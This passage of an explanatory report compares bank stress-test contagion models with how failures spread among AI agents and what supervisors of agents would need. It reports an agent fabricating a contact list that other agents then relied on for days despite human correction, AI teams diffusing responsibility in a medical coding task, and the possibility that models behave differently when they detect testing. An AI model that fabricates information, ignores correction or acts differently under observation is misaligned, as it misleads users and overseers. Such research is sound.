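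New products make the problem worse because they have no history. To show this, Borio and colleagues constructed a test like one a bank might have run in February 2007 on securities backed by pools of loans. These securities had no crisis data, so the test treated them like corporate bonds with the same credit rating, as was common at the time. It assumed the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds and a price fall three times as large as in their worst year since 1990. Even so, for every rating except the highest, prices fell much further than the test predicted.

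The paradox can also affect the newer contagion models. The Bank of England's solvency contagion model uses share prices to estimate the volatility of a bank's assets. In the earlier example, bank A loses 4 of its 7 units of capital and then has a 29% chance of default if the yearly volatility of its assets is 3%. If a calm market lowers the volatility estimate to 2%, the chance of default falls to 11% and bank B marks down its loan by 0.4 instead of 0.9, even though neither bank's balance sheet has changed. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the share prices cover a crisis as well as a calm period.

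The Bank of England has tried to counteract the paradox by making its scenarios harsher as a boom develops. The Independent Evaluation Office noted in 2019 that this approach had yet to go through a full financial cycle, and some outsiders doubted that the Bank would ease the test in a downturn. In 2020, during the pandemic, the Bank ran a reverse stress test, which worked out how bad the economy would have to get before banks lost as much capital as in the previous year's scenario. Borio and colleagues had recommended something similar, a search for the system's breaking point. Reverse stress testing would be a better way to use a model with thresholds, such as RAMSI, because finding the scenario that triggers the first failure shows how far away the threshold is.

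Borio and colleagues were particularly doubtful about network models. They compared a financial crisis to a tsunami that sweeps away everything, rather than a force that knocks over dominoes one by one. In their view, trouble comes mainly from institutions owning similar assets and from investors fleeing all of them indiscriminately. Much of the later evidence fits this view. The ECB attributed its second-round losses in 2025 to fire sales and falling fund shares, and the contagious failures in RAMSI's most closely studied simulation happened because the banks resembled one another.

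They still saw two good uses for data on who owes what to whom. One is to avoid counting the same capital twice when institutions own stakes in each other, as the small and large Raiffeisen banks do. The other is to help authorities manage a crisis that has already started, provided the data are very detailed and available in real time.

Borio and colleagues also expected little from repeatedly asking firms how they would react, because firms have reasons to misreport and their models may be wrong. The Bank of England's system-wide exercise later used this method. That objection does not undermine its finding about repos, because a supervisor can spot a contradiction between borrowers' and lenders' forecasts without trusting either. Borio and colleagues noted that adding up banks' answers can expose such inconsistencies, for example when banks report gains in market share that cannot all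 be true.

They were less critical of stress tests as a whole, which they thought worked well once a crisis had begun, when the weak points were visible and people were willing to believe bad news. The best example is the US test of 2009, which established how much more capital each large bank needed. The official who gave the Bank of England's 2025 speech had worked on that test and credited it with stemming the crisis. The 2009 test assessed each bank separately and did not trace losses from one to another.

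### Four uses, and the evidence for each

**Setting capital requirements** is the best documented use of stress tests but has almost no documented connection with contagion modules. The Bank of England's 2016 and 2017 tests influenced banks' capital plans and buffers through first-round losses. Under the Bank's 2024 framework, results inform its decisions on buffers but do not determine them mechanically. A contagion estimate could therefore influence a decision without appearing in the explanation, but there is no published example of this.

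**Ranking institutions** with the modules has some support. The clearest case is the IMF's simulation for Austria, although the IMF also had other reasons to worry about the Raiffeisen sector. Regulators also officially rank the largest banks to decide which must hold extra capital. For global banks, they use indicators in five categories: size, interconnectedness, complexity, cross-border activity and how easily others could replace the bank's services. They count a bank's links without simulating its failure. This method is cruder than simulation, but banks can check the calculation, and it does not depend on an uncertain loss given default. It is also consistent with the Bank of England's simulated networks, in which the failure of a bank with more links did more harm.

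There is stronger evidence that stress tests help **find gaps in data**. Borio and colleagues credit the tests with improving historical data on property prices, interbank exposures and individual loans, which authorities might otherwise have ignored, thrown away or never collected. The Basel Committee says authorities have used what they learned from checking stress test data to improve their regular reporting. The Bank of England says its exploratory tests revealed gaps in banks' own data and models.

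Building the contagion modules showed supervisors which data they lacked, because they had to fill in an exposure matrix and could see which cells were empty. The ECB's large-exposure reports, for example, improved after staff had struggled to use them. But supervisors did not always fill the gaps they found. In the UK, data on links between firms has been shrinking, and in Austria, better network data has been a low priority.

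**Structuring discussion** is the benefit that Borio and colleagues stress most. A stress test requires economists whose models usually leave out banks, risk managers who think in statistical factors, and supervisors who look at one bank at a time to explain their views using the same scenario. The Independent Evaluation Office saw this at the Bank of England, where the committee responsible for the whole system and the one responsible for individual firms made key decisions on the tests in joint meetings. Discussion sometimes led to rule changes. For example, the 2014 test showed that risk weights on mortgages rose sharply in a downturn, which increased banks' capital needs just when they were losing money, and the Bank later took steps to limit this.

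Most of the evidence for this fourth use is testimony from people who run or take part in the tests. They are in the best position to know, but they also have reasons to be positive. Most of the evidence also concerns stress tests in general, not contagion modules. Firms in the system-wide exercise did see findings about contagion, but most sellers of corporate bonds barely changed their plans in response.

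Contagion modules may also have drawbacks. Some banks and supervisors told the Independent Evaluation Office that the annual test could crowd out other work on risk, as banks concentrated on passing it. Borio and colleagues warned of "risk-spotting fatigue", in which people stop listening because successive tests produce nearly the same results. A module that shows negligible contagion year after year could well cause this fatigue.

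### Why measured contagion is so small

A low contagion figure may mean that the danger is small, that rules introduced after 2008 have reduced it, or that the model omits the channels that matter. The last explanation is worth taking seriously because early studies mostly found that contagion was unlikely, even though their data came from years when banks had much less capital than they do now, and the crisis came soon afterwards.

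One way to tell the explanations apart is to run the same model on data from a period now known to have been dangerous. If the model also produces a low contagion figure for that period, its low figure for today is not evidence that the risk is low. The Bank of England's solvency contagion model passes this check, since its estimated losses on 2008 data are large. Regulators had also encouraged both of the changes that explain the later fall, higher capital and smaller exposures between banks. The success of the rules is therefore the best explanation for the fall in losses from unpaid or marked-down loans among the seven UK lenders. The check is imperfect because the 2008 figure is an upper limit and covers only UK lenders.

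That conclusion does not extend to the whole financial system. Covi and Škrinjarić found that amplification still mattered for UK banks once they modelled several channels together. Links through other institutions have also replaced some of the links between banks. Several experts told the Independent Evaluation Office that risks were moving out of the large banks. According to the official's speech, by 2025 non-banks owned about half of all UK financial assets and had provided half of the outstanding loans to companies. Banks lend to these non-banks, largely through repos. A matrix of loans between banks would show this change as a reduction in contagion risk, even though the system-wide exercise found that banks' lending to non-banks could be a serious weakness.

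Supervisors should therefore apply a low figure only to the channel that produced it. The 2016 and 2017 results are good evidence that one UK lender's losses would not have done much damage to the other six through the loans between them, but poor evidence about funds that depend on the same lenders, or about depositors who lose confidence in several banks at once.

### The bank failures of March 2023

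Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with many technology companies as customers, failed on 10 March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit. After it sold some of the bonds at a loss, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Signature Bank in New York failed on 12 March. On 19 March the Swiss authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse, one of the world's largest banks.

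Most of the modules would have shown very little contagion from SVB. SVB owed most of its debts to customers rather than other banks, so the solvency contagion model would have found few loans to mark down. Signature did not fail because of a loan to SVB. The model might also have missed how weak SVB was, because accounting rules allowed the bank to value many of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them, which kept the losses out of its reported capital. CoMap includes lost funding only if a failed institution had provided it. A fire-sale model would probably have shown small effects, since most of SVB's bonds were easy to sell. Their prices had already fallen because interest rates had risen.

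RAMSI would have come closest to explaining how the trouble spread. Its similarity points match what happened, since investors and depositors did turn on banks that looked like SVB. But it would probably have missed the first failure. Its funding indicators measure a bank's reliance on market borrowing, so a bank financed by customer deposits would have looked safe. The system-wide exercise could have revealed the danger only if the Bank had questioned large depositors, and few would have predicted in a calm month that they would empty their accounts within hours.

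The choice of scenario mattered too. SVB had grown too recently to be in the Federal Reserve's main test, and the test's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had interest rates falling, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds. The Bank of England had tested its banks against rising rates in 2017. The IMF's 2016 note had warned that an authority with only one or two detailed scenarios may miss the relevant threat, and suggested that supervisors also run many rougher ones. A contagion module can't make up for a poorly chosen scenario, because it has nothing to pass on if every bank stays healthy.

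Credit Suisse failed in a different way. The Bank of England official said in the 2025 speech that Credit Suisse had passed many stress tests and that a lack of capital had not caused its collapse. Any model that starts from a fall in capital would therefore have started too late. Credit Suisse was also outside the Bank of England's contagion matrix. In 2016 the IMF had pointed out that eight of the 15 biggest banks in the UK were foreign, and recommended including the largest foreign banks in the test. The Bank again decided against this in its 2024 framework, arguing that testing only their UK operations could give false comfort and that their home authorities were better placed to test the whole group. This is reasonable, but Credit Suisse had passed its tests at home as well.

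It is unclear how far the contagion of March 2023 would have spread without help, because the US authorities protected all deposits at SVB and Signature and offered other banks emergency loans, and the Swiss authorities supported the takeover with public money. Their decisions raised the question that the earliest contagion studies had tried to answer: who else would fail if this bank did? A simulation that starts by assuming the failure is well suited to that question, even if it could not have predicted the run. But it would need current data, and the balance sheets behind the Bank of England's annual results were 11 months old when the results were published.

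## Whether failures among AI agents spread as losses do among banks

Using a contagion module to trace failures among AI agents would first require deciding what each part of the module stands for. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) attempt much of this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work for the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own. The table draws partly on their comparison.

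| Part of the module | Among banks | Closest counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | A bank | A deployed agent, or all the agents that run on one model |
| Exposure | Money lent to another bank | Dependence on another agent's output |
| Capital | Assets minus debts | None, though limits and checks do part of its work |
| Failure point | Losses exceed capital, or capital falls below a minimum | A standard that someone sets for each task |
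| Loss given default | Share of the loan that creditors lose | Share of the harm left after detection and repair |
| Scenario | A recession or market crash | A faulty model update, an outage or an error in shared data |

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A bank is a legal entity with one balance sheet. An agent consists of a language model, which does the planning, and software that turns the model's output into actions. An operator can start a hundred copies of an agent and delete them an hour later, so it is unclear whether a supervisor should count a hundred institutions or one. The copies are separate for the purpose of tracing an error from task to task, but they are closer to a single institution for judging how many could fail at once.

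An exposure matrix for agents could record how often each agent uses another's output and how likely it is to accept a wrong one. But it would not limit the damage the way an exposure between banks limits a loss, since a bank cannot lose more on a loan than it lent. Ten agents can copy the same wrong figure, and each gets the whole error while the agent that produced it still has it too. The damage depends on what the recipients do next, because a wrong price might spoil one summary or trigger a thousand purchases.

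An operator can limit the harm an agent can do by restricting its permissions. Nagaraj and Lee treat an agent's "blast radius", the harm it could do with all its permissions, as the counterpart of a bank's exposure. An agent that can spend at most $500 can lose no more than that on bad purchases. But a limit on each agent does not limit their combined losses. If 40 such agents accept the same wrong price, they can lose $20,000.

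Nagaraj and Lee say capital is the one part with no counterpart at all among AI agents. Capital offsets losses because both are sums of money, whereas an agent might leak a customer's records in one step and make a wrong payment in the next, and these harms have no common unit. Capital can also cover any loss, but hours of human review cannot restore deleted files. And capital works after the event, which helps only if money can repair the harm, and it cannot make a leaked secret private again. This argument is convincing for the agent itself, but less so for its operator, which usually has its own capital and could compensate a customer for a wrong payment.

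Spending limits and checks before acting serve part of the purpose of capital, because they keep a loss small or prevent it. Every loss reduces capital, but limits and checks do not necessarily weaken with use. A software check that rejects one false invoice works just as well on the next. Human reviewers fall in between, because too many errors can overwhelm them.

An AI agent has no capital, so it has no natural failure point. It may process nine invoices correctly, get the tenth wrong and then work correctly again, so someone has to define failure for each task. An agent has more chances to fail on a long task. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, an agent that has a probability *h* of taking a harmful action at each step has a probability of 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup> of taking at least one over *T* steps. If *h* is 0.1%, the probability over 500 steps is 39%. Authorities usually step in when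 a bank fails, but a faulty agent keeps producing output until somebody notices.

Loss given default translates more easily to AI agents. If operators detect 80% of the harm and can undo half of what they detect, 60% of the harm remains. If nobody can undo an action, 100% remains, however good the detection is.

Stress scenarios are harder to write for AI agents than for banks because there is little history to draw on. The cause of a failure may also be an attacker who, unlike a recession, adapts to the defences. But agents are much easier to experiment on. Researchers can copy a group of agents, plant an error and watch whether it spreads, whereas a supervisor cannot make a real bank fail to see which others follow. The results are not fully reliable, since a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

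### How one fault multiplies

Suppose that each faulty agent passes its output to three others, and that each of them accepts it unchecked with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.2, every fault creates 0.6 new ones on average. The expected total, counting the first, is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

At *q* = 0.4, each fault creates 1.2 new ones, so the terms get larger and the spread can keep growing. The turning point is *q* = 1/3, where each fault creates one new one. Better checking helps most just below this point. Reducing *q* from 0.3 to 0.25 cuts the average total from 10 faulty agents to 4, while reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the total only from 1.4 to 1.2.

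Even at *q* = 0.4, there is a 56% chance that the fault dies out by luck. If it takes hold, it spreads until too many of the recipients already have it. For a large fleet with links placed at random, Nagaraj and Lee give the share of agents that such an outbreak reaches, *S*, as the solution of

*S* = 1 − e<sup>−*RS*</sup>

where *R* is the number of new faults that each fault creates. At *R* = 1.2, *S* is about 31%. Cascades among banks can take off suddenly too, as the three-bank example showed, but they use up a fixed stock of loans, whereas every agent that accepts a fault can pass on another full copy.

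Suppose that 40 of 100 agents run on the same model, and an update makes it misread dates. All 40 fail at once, even without links between them. This is more than the 31 agents an outbreak would reach at *q* = 0.4, and checks between agents would not have prevented it.

Links still matter after a failure of this kind, because each of the 40 can pass its output on. With 40% of the fleet faulty from the start, the equation becomes *S* = 1 − 0.6 × e<sup>−*RS*</sup>, which gives these approximate numbers of faulty agents out of 100:

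| What fails first | No links | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 2.5 on average | About 31, unless the fault dies out |
| A model that 40 agents share | 40 | 58 | 76 |

At *q* = 0.2, a single fault hardly spreads, but 40 simultaneous faults cause another 18 agents to fail. The probability *q* may also be higher among agents that share a model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that such agents tend to have the same blind spots, so they are worse at catching one another's errors.

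### Groups that fail without a faulty member

Experiments have also found failures that don't require any agent to pass on an error. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model: write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose how to balance them. In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts, one for each of eight coders.

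The teams' programs usually missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower, which means it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. So an operator cannot predict how a team will do on one task from how it did on another.

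Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program, to notice the patients it missed and to fix the problem. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender.

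Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work consistently closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification. A contagion module would miss the problem because it starts from a failed institution, and this problem could arise even if every coder did what the manager asked.

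*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. The table shows how much of the best achievable value each arrangement delivered.

| Model | One agent serving every user | One agent per user, with messages | One agent per user, no messages |
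|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Larger teams tended to stall. As teams whose agents could message each other grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams' results at every size.

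Cutting off messages made these teams much worse, but it helped in another setting. When agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 81% of patients without direct messages and 69.5% with them. In both cases, all the agents could read shared patient notes. Adding three rules to the instructions, including one against offering patients anything other than a same-day visit, helped more than removing messages. It raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

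In the basic banking module, links only pass on losses, so removing a link never makes the outcome worse. But a link between AI agents can carry either an error or the information that would have prevented one, so the number of links in a group of agents is a poor measure of the danger it is in.

### Errors that did spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how an error spreads through teams of agents built with six software frameworks. They put one false statement, an outdated notice about moving a data source, into the first agent's instructions, then counted the agents whose output relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent's output eventually relied on the false statement, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

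Their model of the spread resembles the example above, except that an agent can receive the same claim many times. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that agent *i* currently relies on the claim, its value in the next round is

(1 − *d*) × *s<sub>i</sub>* + (1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*) × (1 − the product of (1 − *q* × *s<sub>j</sub>*) over all agents *j* that send messages to *i*)

Here *q* is the probability that one message leads the recipient to accept the claim in that round, and *d* is the probability that an agent drops it. If *q* is 0.37, an agent has a 37% chance of accepting the claim if it hears it from one convinced sender and a 60% chance if it hears it from two.

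The fitted values of *q* ranged from 0.37 in teams where every agent talked to every other to 0.92 in teams that passed work along in stages. All are above the example's turning point of one third. The fitted value of *d* never exceeded 0.025, so agents hardly ever corrected themselves. The values of *q* are probably too high for ordinary errors, since the researchers made the claim plausible and put it in an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow.

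How far a false statement spread depended heavily on which agent received it first. In two frameworks built around a supervising agent, a false statement given to the supervisor reached the whole team, while one given to a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Ranking agents by potential damage, as the IMF ranks banks, could therefore help operators decide which agents to check most carefully.

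Errors also spread between agents when nobody plants them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 runs that ended with a wrong answer or none. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error originated. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, and the belief then led to an action. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained unused evidence against the error. This suggests that better checks during the runs could have stopped many of these errors. But the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents catch an error in time.

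Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude agent looking for it created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

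Once a bank has written off a bad loan, that loan causes it no further losses. In the AI Village, however, the false file stayed in shared storage, where the next agent could find it and start the search again. The agents ran on different models, but this did not prevent the problem.

### Shared inputs and shared models

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the two routes directly by inserting factual errors into groups of agents answering questions that required information from several documents. They tried six ways of organising the group, with three of Alibaba's Qwen models. When the error was in the input that the agents shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error and could pass it on, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

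This is the best available evidence that common causes do more damage than links. Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, which a group can avoid even when some of its members are mistaken. Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on a false claim, so their finding that one false statement took over nearly every team does not necessarily conflict with this result. When only one agent makes an error, the others also still have correct information to set against it.

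The same work includes something close to an exposure matrix for agents. Yu and colleagues measured how much an error in one agent's output changed the next agent's input, and how much that changed the next agent's own output. They combined these measurements in a matrix *W* and added up the effects along every path through the group:

total effect = (1 + *W* + *W*² + …) × initial effect

This is the sum from the earlier example, with a matrix in place of 0.6. It ends because the group exchanges a limited number of messages.

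The predictions ranked the test conditions by vulnerability in roughly the right order, with an average correlation of 0.84 between predicted and measured rankings. A method that linked the initial error directly to the final output reached 0.47. The predicted size of the damage was less reliable, so such a matrix would be more useful for finding weak points than for forecasting losses. Upper reached the same conclusion about the early bank models.

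A shared input can cause problems even when it contains no error, because agents that react to it identically all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between services. In some groups, all nine agents received the same number, and in others, each received a different one. In two of the models tested, agents chose each service about equally often in both arrangements, but the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity.

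The most important thing deployed agents share may be their underlying model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

Spreading agents across more models would help, but only partly, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

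Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that use language models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers all used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer picked a model at random, the figure was about 20%. If the rankings were random, it would be 0.3%. Using different models thus prevented most of the cases in which every employer rejected an applicant, but left far more of them than independent decisions would. Some of the remaining rejections are harmless, since any good model should rank an unsuitable applicant low.

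Correlations between models' errors are easy to overstate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. But the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

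*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the broader objection that a claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors fall at random, both are right or both are wrong on 68% of the questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each gets 60% of the rest right, again with random errors, that figure rises to 76%, although the models have no flaw in common. The reason for the agreement doesn't matter to a supervisor who only wants to know how many agents might fail together, but it matters to one considering whether to require a mix of models, because a different model may also do badly on the hard questions.

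### Which matters more

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists network effects as one of seven risk factors for systems of many agents, and includes a case study on how networks of AI systems can spread falsehoods and bias. The 2026 experiments leave little doubt that this can happen, but it is still unclear how much such spread matters compared with what agents have in common.

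Nagaraj and Lee argue that the common causes are the core of the problem, because adding more agents does not dilute them. If agents fail independently, the average harm per agent becomes more and more predictable as the fleet grows. If they all depend on one model, the average harm in the worst outcomes approaches

*M* × *p* / (1 − *τ*) + *μ*

where *M* is the harm per agent when the model fails, *p* is the probability that it fails, 1 − *τ* is the share of outcomes that count as the worst, and *μ* is the average harm from the agents' individual errors. Suppose that *M* is 100, *p* is 1% and the worst 5% of outcomes count. The shared failure then adds 20 per agent in those outcomes, compared with 1 on average over all outcomes, whether the fleet has a thousand agents or a million. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their own numbers are only illustrative too, since nobody has yet estimated these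 quantities for real fleets.

If a fleet were divided into five equal, isolated segments, an outbreak that started in one segment could reach only about 6% of agents, instead of 31%. A faulty model would still affect the agents that use it in all five segments.

Links between agents can also create a common cause of failure. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more in a crisis, their errors rise together even when every agent runs on a different model. No experiment has tested whether agents defer more in a crisis. In ordinary conditions, they may be less inclined than people to follow others. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human participants in the original study.

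For now, the evidence favours putting shared models and shared data ahead of links between agents, in line with Borio and colleagues' view of banks. But the case rests heavily on Yu and colleagues' experiment, in which each group answered one question and then stopped, so errors had little chance to grow. The AI Village agents had lasting memories and shared files, and one fabrication persisted among them for four days.

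## What a supervisor of AI agents would need

The banking exercises relied on arrangements that mostly existed before anyone built a contagion model. Supervisors could legally demand data from banks. Every bank needed a licence, so supervisors knew whom to ask. Companies had identifying codes, and banks had to report exposures above set thresholds. If a bank turned out to be weak, supervisors could make it raise capital. In late 2026 some of this exists for the companies that develop AI models and for financial firms that use agents, but much less exists for the agents themselves.

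### Powers to demand data

The EU's AI Act provides the closest equivalent to a bank supervisor's powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the language models that agents run on. It can also evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

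These powers cover the right companies if shared models are the main danger, but they are less useful for tracing errors from agent to agent. A supervisor needs an exposure matrix before harm occurs, and incident reports arrive too late to provide one. The AI Village agents' four-day search for an invented contact list injured nobody and damaged nothing, so it would hardly have counted as a serious incident. A model provider can see the requests an agent sends to its model, but often cannot see who relies on the result.

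Some AI companies have let outside assessors in voluntarily. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. These assessors may see problems that no questionnaire would reveal. But they work inside the companies that build the models, not the many businesses that connect agents to one another, and their access depends on agreements with the companies they assess.

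Financial authorities already have broad powers over firms but have used them lightly for AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), most of the authorities' data collections on AI were voluntary for firms. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected data on whether AI made firms' market behaviour more alike.

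The survey also found that when firms modify a model bought from a supplier, some report it as a third-party model and others as their own. If ten banks modified the same model and five reported it as their own, a supervisor assessing contagion would miss half of the banks that depend on it.

### Knowing whom to ask

AI agents as such don't need a license, so no official list of them exists. The AI Agent Index covers prominent products but doesn't show which businesses use them or for what.

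The gap is narrower in UK finance. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published guidance on AI agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some agent products may need the FCA's authorisation at launch, while others may come under regulation later as they change. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed and scale. If the providers of these agents need authorisation, the FCA will at least have a list of those providers.

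The Bank of England and the FCA also asked financial firms about agents in a survey published in October 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results for firms that answered the full survey:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
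| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

A firm with one experimental agent counts the same here as a firm with thousands, so the figures show how common each kind of agent is among firms but not how much money the agents handle.

The most important suppliers are largely outside the supervised group. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports from the same survey how far firms rely on outside AI for their most important systems. UK law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party, which brings its services to financial firms under the regulators' oversight. The regulators finished the rules in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. In July, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said advances in AI had underlined the importance of putting the regime into operation (*Record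 of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026).

### Telling one agent from another

After the 2008 crisis, authorities introduced the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each company that takes part in financial transactions. Where such codes were missing, ECB staff had to match borrowers by name.

A supervisor of AI agents would need more than a code identifying the company. Firms will need to know which system started a transaction, whom it was acting for and what authority it had, according to Business Quarter's account of the Financial Policy Committee's November 2026 assessment. The FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and how they carry out transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

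In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue for shared technical systems outside the agents themselves. One would tie an agent's actions to a person or company legally responsible for them. Another would give each running agent an identifier, to which others could attach information such as a certificate that it had passed a test. They also propose channels for reporting incidents and ways to reverse an agent's actions. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), proposed logs of what agents do and considered the risk to users' privacy.

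*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues, is about markets in which agents trade with one another. It proposes digitally signed credentials that an agent could show to strangers, and examines how easily trouble in such a market could spread to the human economy. That depends on how freely money and goods can cross between the two, which the authors call permeability. Permeability is low in a game where agents trade tokens that nobody can cash in, and high when agents spend from their users' bank accounts.

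If each copy of an agent had an identifier that also recorded its operator and model version, a supervisor could treat a hundred copies as one institution or as a hundred, depending on the problem. It could follow individual copies to trace an error, or group them by version if it was worried about a faulty update. Filling in an exposure matrix would also require records of which agents use one another's output, which no authority routinely collects.

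### What counts as a large exposure

Banks often report exposures above 10% of their capital. An agent has no capital, so a supervisor would need a different measure. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it, but that doesn't show how many businesses would stop working without the model. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, taking into account the number of business users, which is closer to what a supervisor of contagion would want to know.

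A reporting threshold for each agent would miss the biggest risk, which is many small agents depending on the same model. If a supervisor required reports only on agents that can spend more than £10,000 a day, an operator with 1,000 agents on one model, each limited to £500 a day, would have nothing to report. Together those agents could spend £500,000 a day. A better threshold would apply to the total that all agents on one model version can spend, ideally across operators.

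Even then, what a firm spends on an AI service only partly shows how critical the service is. A cheap model that approves every payment matters more than an expensive one that drafts marketing emails. The FSB found that authorities had difficulty judging how critical an AI service was, because this requires a detailed understanding of how it fits into a firm's operations. Surveys may not be enough to provide that understanding.

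### Remedies other than capital

In finance, supervisors can act on the firm that runs an agent. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), a paper on AI in the financial system, suggests that if AI made trading much more correlated, the authorities might have to adjust their existing work on non-bank borrowing. A fund with less debt can survive larger losses, whether a person or an agent caused them.

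Another remedy is to stop the agents. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need kill switches to limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar suggestion for consumers' agents, made the same month by a member of the AI Consortium, an expert group set up by the Bank and the FCA.

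A kill switch can do harm too. If 40 of 100 agents share a faulty model and a supervisor halts all 40, the work they were doing correctly also stops. The Commission's power to restrict a model has the same drawback on a larger scale. Abruptly withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use would cause the kind of outage a supervisor is trying to prevent.

Precautions taken before a failure are therefore more attractive. An operator could give a new model version to 4 of its 40 agents and wait a day before updating the rest, so that an obvious fault would hit only those 4. It could also keep a second model ready as a backup. Breeden raised a similar idea for cyberattacks, asking whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as under a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. No authority has yet made such precautions a general requirement for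 AI agents, the way capital is for banks.

### What financial authorities have done so far

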